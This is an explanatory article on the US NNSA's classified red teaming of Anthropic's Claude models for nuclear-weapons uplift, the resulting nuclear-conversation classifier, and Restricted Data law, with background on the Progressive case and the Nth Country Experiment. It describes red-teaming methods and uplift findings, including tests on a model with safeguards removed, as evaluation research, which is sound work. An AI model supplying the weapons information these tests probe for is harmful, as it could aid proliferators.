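# Nuclear-risk testing of AI models and the nuclear-conversation classifier: the US National Nuclear Security Administration's work with AI developers

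## Nuclear secrecy law, the NNSA and AI classifiers

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous agency of the US Department of Energy. It looks after the country's nuclear weapons and works to keep terrorists and additional states from acquiring their own. In April 2024 it joined with the AI company Anthropic to test whether Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, might help someone pursue a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff red teamed the models, meaning they deliberately tried to make them produce harmful output. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, that sorts nuclear conversations with Claude into concerning and benign ones.

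Both steps depended on the government more than most AI safety testing does. A company can hire programmers to check whether its model writes good code, but the people who know the right answers about nuclear weapons design work under a secrecy law. That law covers the answers themselves and, as usually interpreted, applies even when they did not come from a secret document.

### What the NNSA does

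The agency's main job is maintaining the nuclear stockpile. The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons underground, so its scientists use computer models, non-nuclear experiments and diagnostic instruments to check that ageing weapons remain safe and would still work, as the Department of Energy explains in *Nuclear Security*. As a result, the government employs people who understand in detail how a weapon works, most of them at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories.

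A smaller part of the agency, the Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation, draws on the same people. According to NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, the office prepares for and responds to nuclear incidents and counters attempts to acquire nuclear capabilities. It runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose specialists can search for a hidden device, disable it and trace where its material came from. Within the office, the Office of Nuclear Threat Science studies improvised bombs that a terrorist group might try to build, the weapons of states new to the technology, and stockpile weapons that a state has lost control of. Its experts also help the intelligence agencies spot troubling activity early.

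All of this requires someone to judge whether an unfamiliar design could work. NNSA's *Advancing Capabilities to Reduce Nuclear Risks* (2022) credits the laboratories' expertise for the office's ability to characterise devices that a non-state group or a proliferating state might try to build. An older NNSA page, *Office of Counterterrorism*, describes other agencies relying on the laboratories' knowledge of weapons design for the same purpose. Assessing a chatbot's answer about a weapon is a similar task. The reviewer has to decide whether the answer is correct and whether it would help its reader get any further.

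Controlling information was part of NNSA's job well before chatbots. Its *Counterterrorism* included "anticipating and preventing non-essential dissemination" of design information for improvised devices among the duties of its nuclear counterterrorism programme. NNSA's *Reducing Global Nuclear Threats* (2021) later named AI, along with advanced manufacturing and cyber tools, as an emerging technology that may shorten the time a weapon takes to develop. The counterterrorism office now uses red teaming to study AI's effect on the nuclear threat, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

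### Restricted Data and the "born secret" doctrine

Most US secrets become classified only when an official decides, under a presidential executive order, that the information needs protection and marks it accordingly. Nuclear weapons information is instead classified from the start. Congress created this exception in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the Act of 1954, which is still in force. According to a history of classification on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), these were the only two US statutes, when it was written, to have set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

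U.S. atomic energy law defines this category, called Restricted Data, very broadly. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, it means "all data concerning (1) design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. "Design" includes drawings, specifications and the research data behind them.

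That wording applies regardless of who produced the data or whether anyone marked them as classified, so lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson give the example of an undergraduate who discovers such information independently. Under this doctrine, the result is classified from that moment, just as it would be in a government laboratory.

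Data leave the Restricted Data category only when the government decides to remove them. The information-control provisions of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* required the Atomic Energy Commission to determine from time to time which data it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The commission no longer exists, and the Department of Energy now holds this authority for the whole government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Under the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification rules on it.

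The same rules make the doctrine less absolute than its nickname suggests. When a private person produces the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department must then notify the public in the Federal Register, though the notice need not reveal any details. On a strict reading of the statute, this process only records that the information was already Restricted Data. It could also mean that private work is not Restricted Data until one of those officials classifies it. The difference matters a good deal to an AI company, and arguments about it usually draw on two episodes from the 1970s.

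### Phillips and *The Progressive*

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a third-year physics student at Princeton, set out to design an atomic bomb on paper. He described himself as a below-average student and wanted to show that if he could do it, almost anyone intelligent could, and the government would have to guard its plutonium better. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, recounts how Phillips wrote the paper for an arms-control seminar that the physicist Freeman Dyson helped to teach. Phillips gathered what he could from public sources, guessed the rest, and got an A. He turned down French and Pakistani callers who asked for a copy. Nobody built the device, and people argued for months about whether it would have worked.

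It is less clear what the government did about the paper. Time magazine reported that Phillips's sources were all public but that the assembled paper became a top-secret document. Zhang and Henderson also write that the government classified it and made distributing it illegal. Lange does not mention classification, and writes that Dyson and Phillips gladly took the story to the press because they wanted people to know that no real secrets remained. The episode is good evidence that a student could collect such material, but much weaker evidence of how officials applied the law.

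Three years later the question came before a court. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how the hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. He had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in Physics Today. On 27 February 1979 the Department of Energy received a copy from the magazine, with a letter asking it to verify the article's technical accuracy. Two officials reviewed the text and concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The department offered to help rewrite those passages so the article could be published. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

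Warren (1979), the federal judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, set out both positions. The magazine argued that any diligent seeker could find the data, and that other countries already had them or could get them. The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that public information can become a secret "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", and that the danger in Morland's text lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Hans Bethe, one of the leading physicists of the wartime bomb project, supported the government with a sworn statement that sizeable portions of the text described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons, and that the public literature did not reveal this design.

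Warren sided with the government and barred publication of the disputed passages while the case went on. To his knowledge, no American court had taken such a step in this fashion before. He thought the article might let a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it some blind alleys. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because one "does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" but needs a large industrial base and many skilled people. To show how much a single idea can matter, he recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an elementary feature of the chain reaction and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that the article contained more than its sources did, because Morland had needed enough expertise to ask the right questions and pick out the relevant facts.

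However, only part of the ruling supports the idea that a compilation of public facts can be secret. Warren also found that the article contained concepts he could not find in the public realm, and he based the injunction on the harm he expected from publication as well as on the statute. No higher court reviewed his reasoning. The government dropped the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit then dismissed the appeals on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The Progressive ran the article as its cover story that November.

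Zhang and Henderson apply the precedent to language models, whose answers also draw together material scattered over a vast amount of text. They argue that a model that gave instructions for a bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data even if it had only combined public sources, and they extend the argument to the weights of some models. The Act punishes disclosure by someone who has "reason to believe" that the data will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson note that a developer that has publicly warned about nuclear misuse of its models would have trouble denying that it had such a reason. They rate the chance of liability as high. One preliminary ruling by one district judge seems to me too little to support that, especially given the requirement of a written decision for private information. Still, the uncertainty alone is a reason for a company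 not to probe the boundary without the government's help.

### Why a company cannot mark its own model's answers

Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance and a reason to need the data. For military staff, the U.S. Code requires the head of the relevant defence agency to certify that the person's duties call for the information and to find that sharing it will not endanger national security. Part 10 of the *Energy* title of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the criteria for eligibility. Cleared people must also work with the data in buildings and on computers that the government has approved for it. The clearance requirement applies in court cases too. When Warren proposed a panel of mediators for the *Progressive* case, including two media representatives and a respected lawyer or retired judge as chair, he noted that its members would need clearance.

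If engineers at an AI company ask their model how part of a weapon works and get a fluent reply, they need to know the correct answer to grade it. For the most important questions, that answer is Restricted Data. The engineers can compare the reply with the open literature, but a model that only matches the literature is less worrying than one that fills a gap in it or corrects an error, and an uncleared reader cannot tell such a correction from a mistake.

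Asking a weapons scientist whether a claim is correct does not solve the problem, because confirming it would itself disclose the secret. When *The Progressive* asked the department to check the accuracy of Morland's article, the officials' objection revealed that parts of it were worth suppressing. Physics Today raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret by trying to protect it. Learning that a claim is wrong can also be useful, since it rules out an approach that would not work. Anthropic says a private company acting alone finds these risks hard to evaluate because the information is sensitive.

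### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a program that assigns each item it receives to a category. Anthropic compares its nuclear classifier to the one in an email spam filter, which sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. The filter's detection rate is the share of spam that it flags, and a false positive is a legitimate message that it flags by mistake. Making the filter stricter usually raises the detection rate but also produces more false positives, so whoever runs it has to choose a balance. For nuclear conversations, Anthropic's example of a false positive is refusing legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, and its example of a missed detection is inadvertently assisting bad actors.

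The base rate is the share of all items that belong to a category, such as the share of mail that is spam. People often leave it out, but it can greatly change how useful a filter is. For example, a filter might catch 95% of spam and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate mail. If 500 of 1,000 messages are spam, it catches 475 of them and wrongly flags 5 legitimate messages, so about 99% of its flags are right. If only 100 of a million messages are spam, it catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate messages, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right.

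In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the share of benign items that the classifier wrongly flags and *b* the base rate, then the share of flags that are right is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is then a poor guide, because a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate in the million-message example. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations with AI systems as rare, and the concerning ones are presumably a small fraction of those, so a test set with a large share of harmful prompts has a far higher *b* than real traffic.

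## What a language model could add to a nuclear weapons effort

Even a perfect classifier would be of little use if the conversations it caught could not help anyone build a weapon. Whether they could help depends on what the person asking still lacks. A weapons effort needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), engineers and workshops that can turn it into a device, money, and information about how to do it. A chatbot can supply only information, though that may include where to find the rest.

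Governments watch fissile material more closely than any other part of a nuclear weapons effort. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enriching uranium or separating plutonium gives off detectable emissions or requires large, visible plants, whereas the last stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore treat the production of material as both the main constraint on a new weapons state and the main warning sign. A model would help mostly with the work that outsiders find hardest to see, but the user would still have to get the material.

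The political scientists Allison and Herzog nevertheless think AI could weaken the constraint. They expect language models to replace some of the skilled people a programme would otherwise have to recruit, and to pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that specialists learn by doing and seldom write down. They also suggest that models could advise on producing the material, and that 3D printing might then let a state make parts that export controls would stop it from buying.

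They put the contest between hiding and finding a weapons programme into a simple formula:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index, *P* is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time *t*, and *D* is the international community's ability to detect. Allison and Herzog start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, in favour of detection. They model *P* as an S-shaped curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. *D* rises in jumps, because governments have tended to improve their monitoring only after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. Between jumps the gap narrows, and *P* may overtake *D*.

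The paper offers the model as a way to structure the problem and does not claim to predict anything. The starting values and growth rates are assumptions, so the model describes what would follow if AI helped proliferators a great deal, not whether it does. The paper also reports a more optimistic view from Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as complexity and weak institutions slowed them in the past. It replies that commercial AI is so common that states probably already have people who are good at using it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison fits desk work better than workshop work, because few people can practise with plutonium the way hobbyists practise with drones.

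### OpenAI's comparison with search engines

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early test of a model with real users, in which red teamers examined GPT-4 on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines and compared how long the research took. In some cases GPT-4 shortened it by several hours without any loss of accuracy. This kind of comparison measures uplift, AI developers' term for the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other available sources.

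OpenAI concluded that the main risk came from GPT-4's ability to produce information that is public but hard to find, in a form that a non-expert can follow. It judged that this would most help individuals and non-state groups without scientific training. The model also gave useful criticism of users' plans for acquiring equipment.

OpenAI still called access to GPT-4 "an insufficient condition for proliferation". Someone would also need specialised equipment, which export controls and licensing rules make difficult to obtain. Many of the model's answers were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained errors that could delay a user. Errors were more common in longer answers and when red teamers asked for multi-step instructions for a radiological device (one that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) or a biochemical compound. OpenAI adds that the model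 repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity.

These results are limited evidence about nuclear weapons. OpenAI's discussion of weapons does not break down the time savings by area or give the number of questions the red teamers asked, and its most specific examples are radiological, chemical and biological. Saving a few hours also matters little in a project that lasts years, unless the saving recurs on hundreds of questions. Allison and Herzog cite OpenAI's report when they write that models may guide less experienced staff through the steps of making a weapon, but the red teamers found GPT-4 unreliable at step-by-step instruction. GPT-4 is more than three years old, though, so its errors are poor evidence about current models. OpenAI's distinction between finding public knowledge and supplying everything else remains more relevant.

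### What the Nth Country Experiment showed

Sixty years ago, the US government checked how far the public literature on nuclear physics, which was already large, could take a small team. Analysts in the 1950s had asked which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to speak of an unspecified "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, the forerunner of Lawrence Livermore, then hired young physicists to play the part of the Nth country. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US records, has compiled what is publicly known about it.

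The laboratory started with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a weapon that would change a small nation's foreign relations if it built a few of them. They could read only open literature but could ask for unclassified computing and technical support. The managers kept them apart from the laboratory's weapons designers and made them communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have revealed whether they were on the right track.

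The work was meant to take a year and took about three. The physicists produced a design and a hypothetical test, and learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, the weapons designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The physicists thought the design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one.

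This experiment is much better evidence than John Phillips's student paper a decade later that secret documents are not essential to a basic design, because specialists with access to the right answers judged the result. It is still only evidence about a design on paper. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory selected strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also argued that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, since understanding is much harder to transfer. In their report, the experimenters mention possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so their isolation may have been imperfect.

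The design work took three person-years by the laboratory's count. An appendix to the report put the cost of a typical plutonium production complex at about $60 million in the money of the time, plus around $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. A perfect AI designer would have saved the imaginary country very little of the total cost. It might matter more to a group that had obtained material but lacked people who knew what to do with it. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, later said that a terrorist group could do it if it were technically very capable and had a lot of resources.

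The declassified files also suggest what a model might add. The physicists held security clearances from the beginning, because any weapon design they produced would be born secret. When the Department of Energy released the reports, its reviewers removed all discussion of the open publications the team had used and deleted those titles from the bibliography. The department evidently considers it sensitive to reveal which public papers were useful, which is close to the argument the government made about compiled information in the *Progressive* case. OpenAI's main worry about GPT-4, its skill at finding obscure public material, was similar.

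### Why nuclear risk takes up so little of Anthropic's system cards

AI developers now publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) defines two levels of concern for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the lower level, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. At the higher level, it can substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Anthropic measures this help against what a person could have done with the tools available in 2023.

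Both definitions cover nuclear weapons, but nearly all the testing concerns biology. Anthropic ran virology tasks, trials in which people worked with and without the model, and red teaming by biodefence specialists. On the nuclear side it writes that it runs no internal evaluations. It leaves these to the NNSA, which gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance in return, and it does not publish the results. (The card dates this partnership from February 2024, two months earlier than Anthropic's announcement of the classifier.)

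Later cards drop the word nuclear from the thresholds. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons among the areas assessed, alongside automated AI research and misalignment. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines its two weapons thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. Weapons development in general comes up under a separate threshold, for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security.

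Anthropic says it concentrates on biology because it gives priority to the risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. Another reason to focus on biology is that a nuclear weapon needs a substance that takes an industrial plant to make. Secrecy is also a reason, because a company whose staff cannot grade a model's answers about weapons has to leave the grading to someone else, however serious the risk is. The thin public record on nuclear capability may therefore mean that models do badly on nuclear questions, or that the NNSA has results it cannot share.

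### Can a model know what nobody taught it?

Heidy Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help someone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". In the institute's summary of her view, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

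Her factual premise is plausible. Anthropic describes Claude's training data as public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and text it generated itself, and nothing in that description suggests classified documents. But her conclusion also depends on the assumptions that the knowledge a bomb-maker lacks is secret and that a model cannot work out anything missing from its training data.

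The assumption about secrecy is the weaker of the two. The three Nth Country physicists had no classified data either. If they could reach a credible design from the open literature, then a model trained on far more of that literature has had access to most of the written information needed, and the lack of secret documents in its training is weak evidence that it couldn't help.

The other assumption is better supported. The physicists succeeded by reasoning for years about what was missing from the literature, and Frank thought this took unusually good physicists. In the September card, Anthropic lists weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and poor technical calibration among the shortcomings of Mythos 5.1. Its red teamers, working on biological and chemical weapons with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed, found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and dose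 and yield figures that were guesses. The model tended to converge on the same design however they prompted it. Nobody has shown publicly that it behaves similarly in nuclear physics, but if it does, it could not do what Dobson and Selden did.

But a model can be useful to a group with weak expertise without producing new ideas. The same red teamers rated Mythos 5.1 highly as a partner for reviewing and combining scientific literature. The biologists among them gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which on Anthropic's scale means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of three chemists compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated an Anthropic model at the level of a world leader in the field.

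Anthropic also reports a tabletop exercise in which PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Some of the biologists specialized in plant disease and others were general microbiologists. The plant-disease specialists' teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. This exercise comes closest to the worry about nuclear weapons, because it suggests that a model can bring a competent scientist near a specialist's level on a planning task. But all the biologists had doctorates, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

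It is less certain how much an untrained user would gain. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. A physicist could discard a wrong figure and keep the useful references, but someone without that training might follow the figure for months. OpenAI's 2023 observation about errors that delay a user therefore probably still applies to some extent.

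When Anthropic announced the classifier, it argued that developers need to watch closely whether increasingly capable models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. That argument does not depend on current models being dangerous. Anthropic had been more specific in October 2024, in a passage that Zhang and Henderson quote. It wrote that about a year earlier it had warned that models might pose real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and that it now believed the risks were "substantially closer". That period ends about now. The forecast looks reasonable for biology, since Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to help someone with basic training produce a known weapon, although it is not certain that they can. No comparable result is public for nuclear weapons.

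Precaution is still a fair reason to build a filter early, since a developer that waited for public proof that models can help a nuclear weapons effort might wait indefinitely while the relevant tests stayed classified. But precaution doesn't show that models can provide such help yet, and Khlaaf's doubt that they can remains reasonable until someone able to grade their answers publishes a result.

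## How the NNSA tested AI models in a classified setting

In 2024, NNSA staff who could grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons began questioning Anthropic's models on computers approved for Top Secret work. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published the findings. The public account comes from press reports, a presidential memorandum and a paragraph that Anthropic has repeated, nearly unchanged, in successive system cards. These sources are enough to reconstruct the procedure in outline, but not to judge how good the test was.

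### When the testing began

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the work. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it says it has had a formal partnership with the NNSA since February 2024. In a February 2025 post about an event for national laboratory scientists, it says that in April 2024 it became the first leading developer to evaluate a model with the NNSA and the laboratories in a Top Secret environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which made the work public in November 2024, the red teaming also began in April.

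The partners probably made their agreement in February and ran the first test in April. Anthropic did not release Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model tested, until March 2024, which fits this order. The company's August 2025 announcement of the classifier dates the partnership itself to April, but only in a one-line summary written more than a year later, whereas the system cards give February as the date of a "formal partnership".

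### How the test worked

People normally send questions to Claude over the internet. NNSA staff could not do this, because their questions would have ended up on systems that the government had not approved for secrets. Axios reports that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Amazon runs separate cloud facilities for Top Secret work, so a copy of the model could run there without the conversations leaving.

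Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle of Anthropic's three models at the time. Claude 3 Opus was more capable, so a reassuring result for Sonnet would not have ruled out nuclear risks from all the models already on sale.

NNSA staff then red teamed the model. According to Axios, they wanted to make sure it was not giving out potentially dangerous information and to see whether people could abuse it to find harmful uses of nuclear energy, such as weapons. A tester can check for dangerous information by asking for particular facts. Testing for abuse probably takes longer, because the tester has to play someone with a goal and base each question on the previous answer. Anthropic's post about the laboratory event gives a wider purpose, to learn how language models may add to nuclear risks or help address them, so some of the testing may have looked at useful applications.

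Cleared experts judged the replies. Wendin Smith, who then ran counterterrorism and counterproliferation at the NNSA, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation." Although Smith was speaking about the official's own agency, the claim is hard to dispute because Smith's office was already responsible for determining whether an unfamiliar weapon design would work.

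Anthropic learned much less than the experts did. It says that the "NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic", in order to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic does not explain what these metrics are. They might be ratings for each subject area or the share of replies that worried the experts, but they presumably do not include the replies themselves. Programmers normally start from an example of a fault when they fix it, but here the examples had to stay in the secure environment. The NNSA later drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators for the company, which was a way around this problem.

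The pilot ran until February 2025 so that the NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had red teamed its models for a year before the two sides began developing safeguards together, and that the evaluations were continuing. A federal ban on Anthropic interrupted the relationship in 2026.

Both models that Axios names were already public when the NNSA tested them. Claude 3 Sonnet had been out for about a month when the red teaming started, and Anthropic had unveiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The pilot could show what people already had access to, but it could not have held back either release. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to a stricter arrangement, under which the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would test their models for national security risks before release.

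Anthropic also had a commercial interest in getting Claude onto classified computers. A week before it announced the NNSA work, it had joined Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company, to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the NNSA partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in Top Secret environments, which sounds more like preparing a product than testing a hazard. The partnership could serve both purposes, since a hazard test also needs a working installation. Axios reports, only as Anthropic's belief, that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before. That claim is useful for selling Claude as well as relevant to safety research.

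### Why the whole exchange may be secret

Besides the difficulty of grading, another reason to work in a classified environment is that a specialist's questions can themselves reveal sensitive information. If a weapons designer asks about an obscure property of a material, a careful reader can infer that the property matters. The managers of the Nth Country Experiment had the same worry about an expert's facial expression, and a long list of test questions from the weapons laboratories would reveal far more. Some questions might also draw on intelligence about what particular groups or states have tried.

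The model's answers are also a problem, because it could combine public sources into something the law treats as Restricted Data. On an ordinary commercial server, people without clearance would then have that text. In the secure environment, it appears on a system built to hold secrets, where the people who see it are authorized to do so.

Top Secret is the highest of three classification levels, which reflect how much damage a disclosure would do. Restricted Data is a category based on subject matter, and information in it can be classified at any of the three levels. Anthropic and Axios mention only the level. It is not public whether the staff who tested Claude 3 Sonnet could include Restricted Data in their questions.

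Even an overall score could be sensitive, because a high one would help a proliferator choose a model, though it would reveal nothing about weapon design. Publishing only the low scores would not help, because people would assume that any unpublished score was high. A fixed rule of publishing nothing avoids this problem, which is the best defence of the NNSA's practice, but it also means that outsiders cannot judge whether a test was careful.

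### Zhang and Henderson on models as Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot's answer could be Restricted Data, and they extend this argument to the model itself. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can filter the outputs, and they think only those outputs might be born secret. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters, because the developer has published its parameters, or weights. If such a model contains nuclear information that the public can retrieve, the model might be born secret from the moment training put the information there, though they allow that this might apply only to the weights responsible for that information.

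That last idea would be hard to put into practice because a language model does not store a fact in a single place from which it could be removed. The distinction between open and closed models is also hard to reconcile with the Atomic Energy Act, which defines Restricted Data by what the data concern, regardless of who can access them. If nuclear information in an open model's weights counts, the same information in a closed model's weights should too, and the developer's uncleared engineers would be holding it. The distinction makes more sense if the question is who is communicating the data, since publishing weights hands over everything in them, while running a filtered service does not.

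If officials took up this argument, Zhang and Henderson write, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the Act. For an open-weight model, the court order would have to come before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

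Zhang and Henderson's argument is a reasonable warning to developers, but no court ruling directly supports it. They rely on the 1979 *Progressive* case, which they acknowledge is not binding, and cite no decision that applies the Act to a language model. A judge would first have to accept that a private party's information can be Restricted Data before the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy has declared it so in writing. The judge would then face questions that the *Progressive* case did not raise, such as whether a company "communicates" a reply it has not read, or whether a file of numbers is data "concerning" weapons design.

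If NNSA staff had drawn Restricted Data out of Claude 3 Sonnet during the classified tests, the agency would have learned that a model already in public use could give the information to any of its users. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has said publicly what it would have done.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds in advance for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to give guidance on how to test for it. They note that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller developers need a proper procedure. They would also test systems that can carry out research on their own, since a model with tools might reconstruct a secret that its training data didn't contain. They think federal law may already override state attempts to regulate the same information, such as parts of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill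 that the legislature passed in 2024. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people get access to models that can work out the secrets. Governments might then do better to intervene at a later stage, which in the nuclear case would presumably mean guarding fissile material.

### The October 2024 memorandum

In October 2024, about six months after the NNSA started testing Claude, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. It put the AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and other risks. It explicitly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's tests and assigned it to the Department of Energy. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

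The instructions to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, give the most detailed public picture of a full testing programme. The department had 120 days to seek to develop a system for "rapid systematic testing" of nuclear and radiological risks, able to run classified and unclassified tests and to use Restricted Data and classified threat information. It was to build regularly updated automated tests and an interface for manual red teaming. It also had to work out the technical and legal means of moving both open-weight and proprietary models into its facilities quickly and securely.

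Within 180 days, the department was to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model, finishing no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model at the right classification level. Because the 30-day limit ran from the date of receipt, a developer could release the model to the public first. The testers were to examine the model as it came and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. The public accounts of the Claude pilot describe red teaming by people and do not mention fine-tuning or automated tests.

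Within 270 days, and then at least once a year, the department was to send the President an assessment that summarised the findings for each model and commented on whether the testing methods were adequate. The assessment would also recommend any corrective action, including action to "prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act. The memorandum does not state that a model can hold or disclose Restricted Data, but this provision was evidently included in case testers encountered the problem.

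They also saw a risk in documents that the government had already released. The memorandum tells the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider whether their declassification rules still work, because AI systems have extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymised data. Documents such as the Nth Country reports, which have a censored bibliography, might need another review.

The Department of Energy welcomed its new role. In the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), Jill Hruby, then the NNSA's administrator, said that the government had a responsibility to evaluate AI's potential impacts. But all the memorandum's deadlines for nuclear testing fell after Biden left office in January 2025, and Axios noted in November 2024 that nobody knew whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. The work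 with Anthropic continued at first, since the classifier appeared seven months into the new administration. This is weaker evidence that the wider programme survived, because that programme was supposed to cover other developers' models as well.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic's paragraph on nuclear risk hardly changed over the year after it appeared in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All Anthropic writes about the outcome of the tests is that "we do not publish the results of these evaluations" and that the results help to shape safety measures, which the two sides develop together. The paragraph also includes the sentence about high-level metrics and praises the partnership as an example of "rigorous third-party testing in sensitive domains". The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, repeat all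 this with trivial changes.

None of the three cards says whether the NNSA found anything worrying. "Rigorous" is Anthropic's own description, and the card gives readers no way to check it. The paragraph also doesn't mention the plan Anthropic told Axios about in November 2024, which was to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

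It is also hard to tell which models the NNSA tested. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025), the company ran no new evaluations with government partners before releasing Claude Opus 4.1 because the model was only a small improvement on its predecessor. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic skipped external expert red teaming in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that model's system card still includes the usual paragraph about the NNSA. The paragraph describes a standing relationship, so it does not show that the NNSA tested that model.

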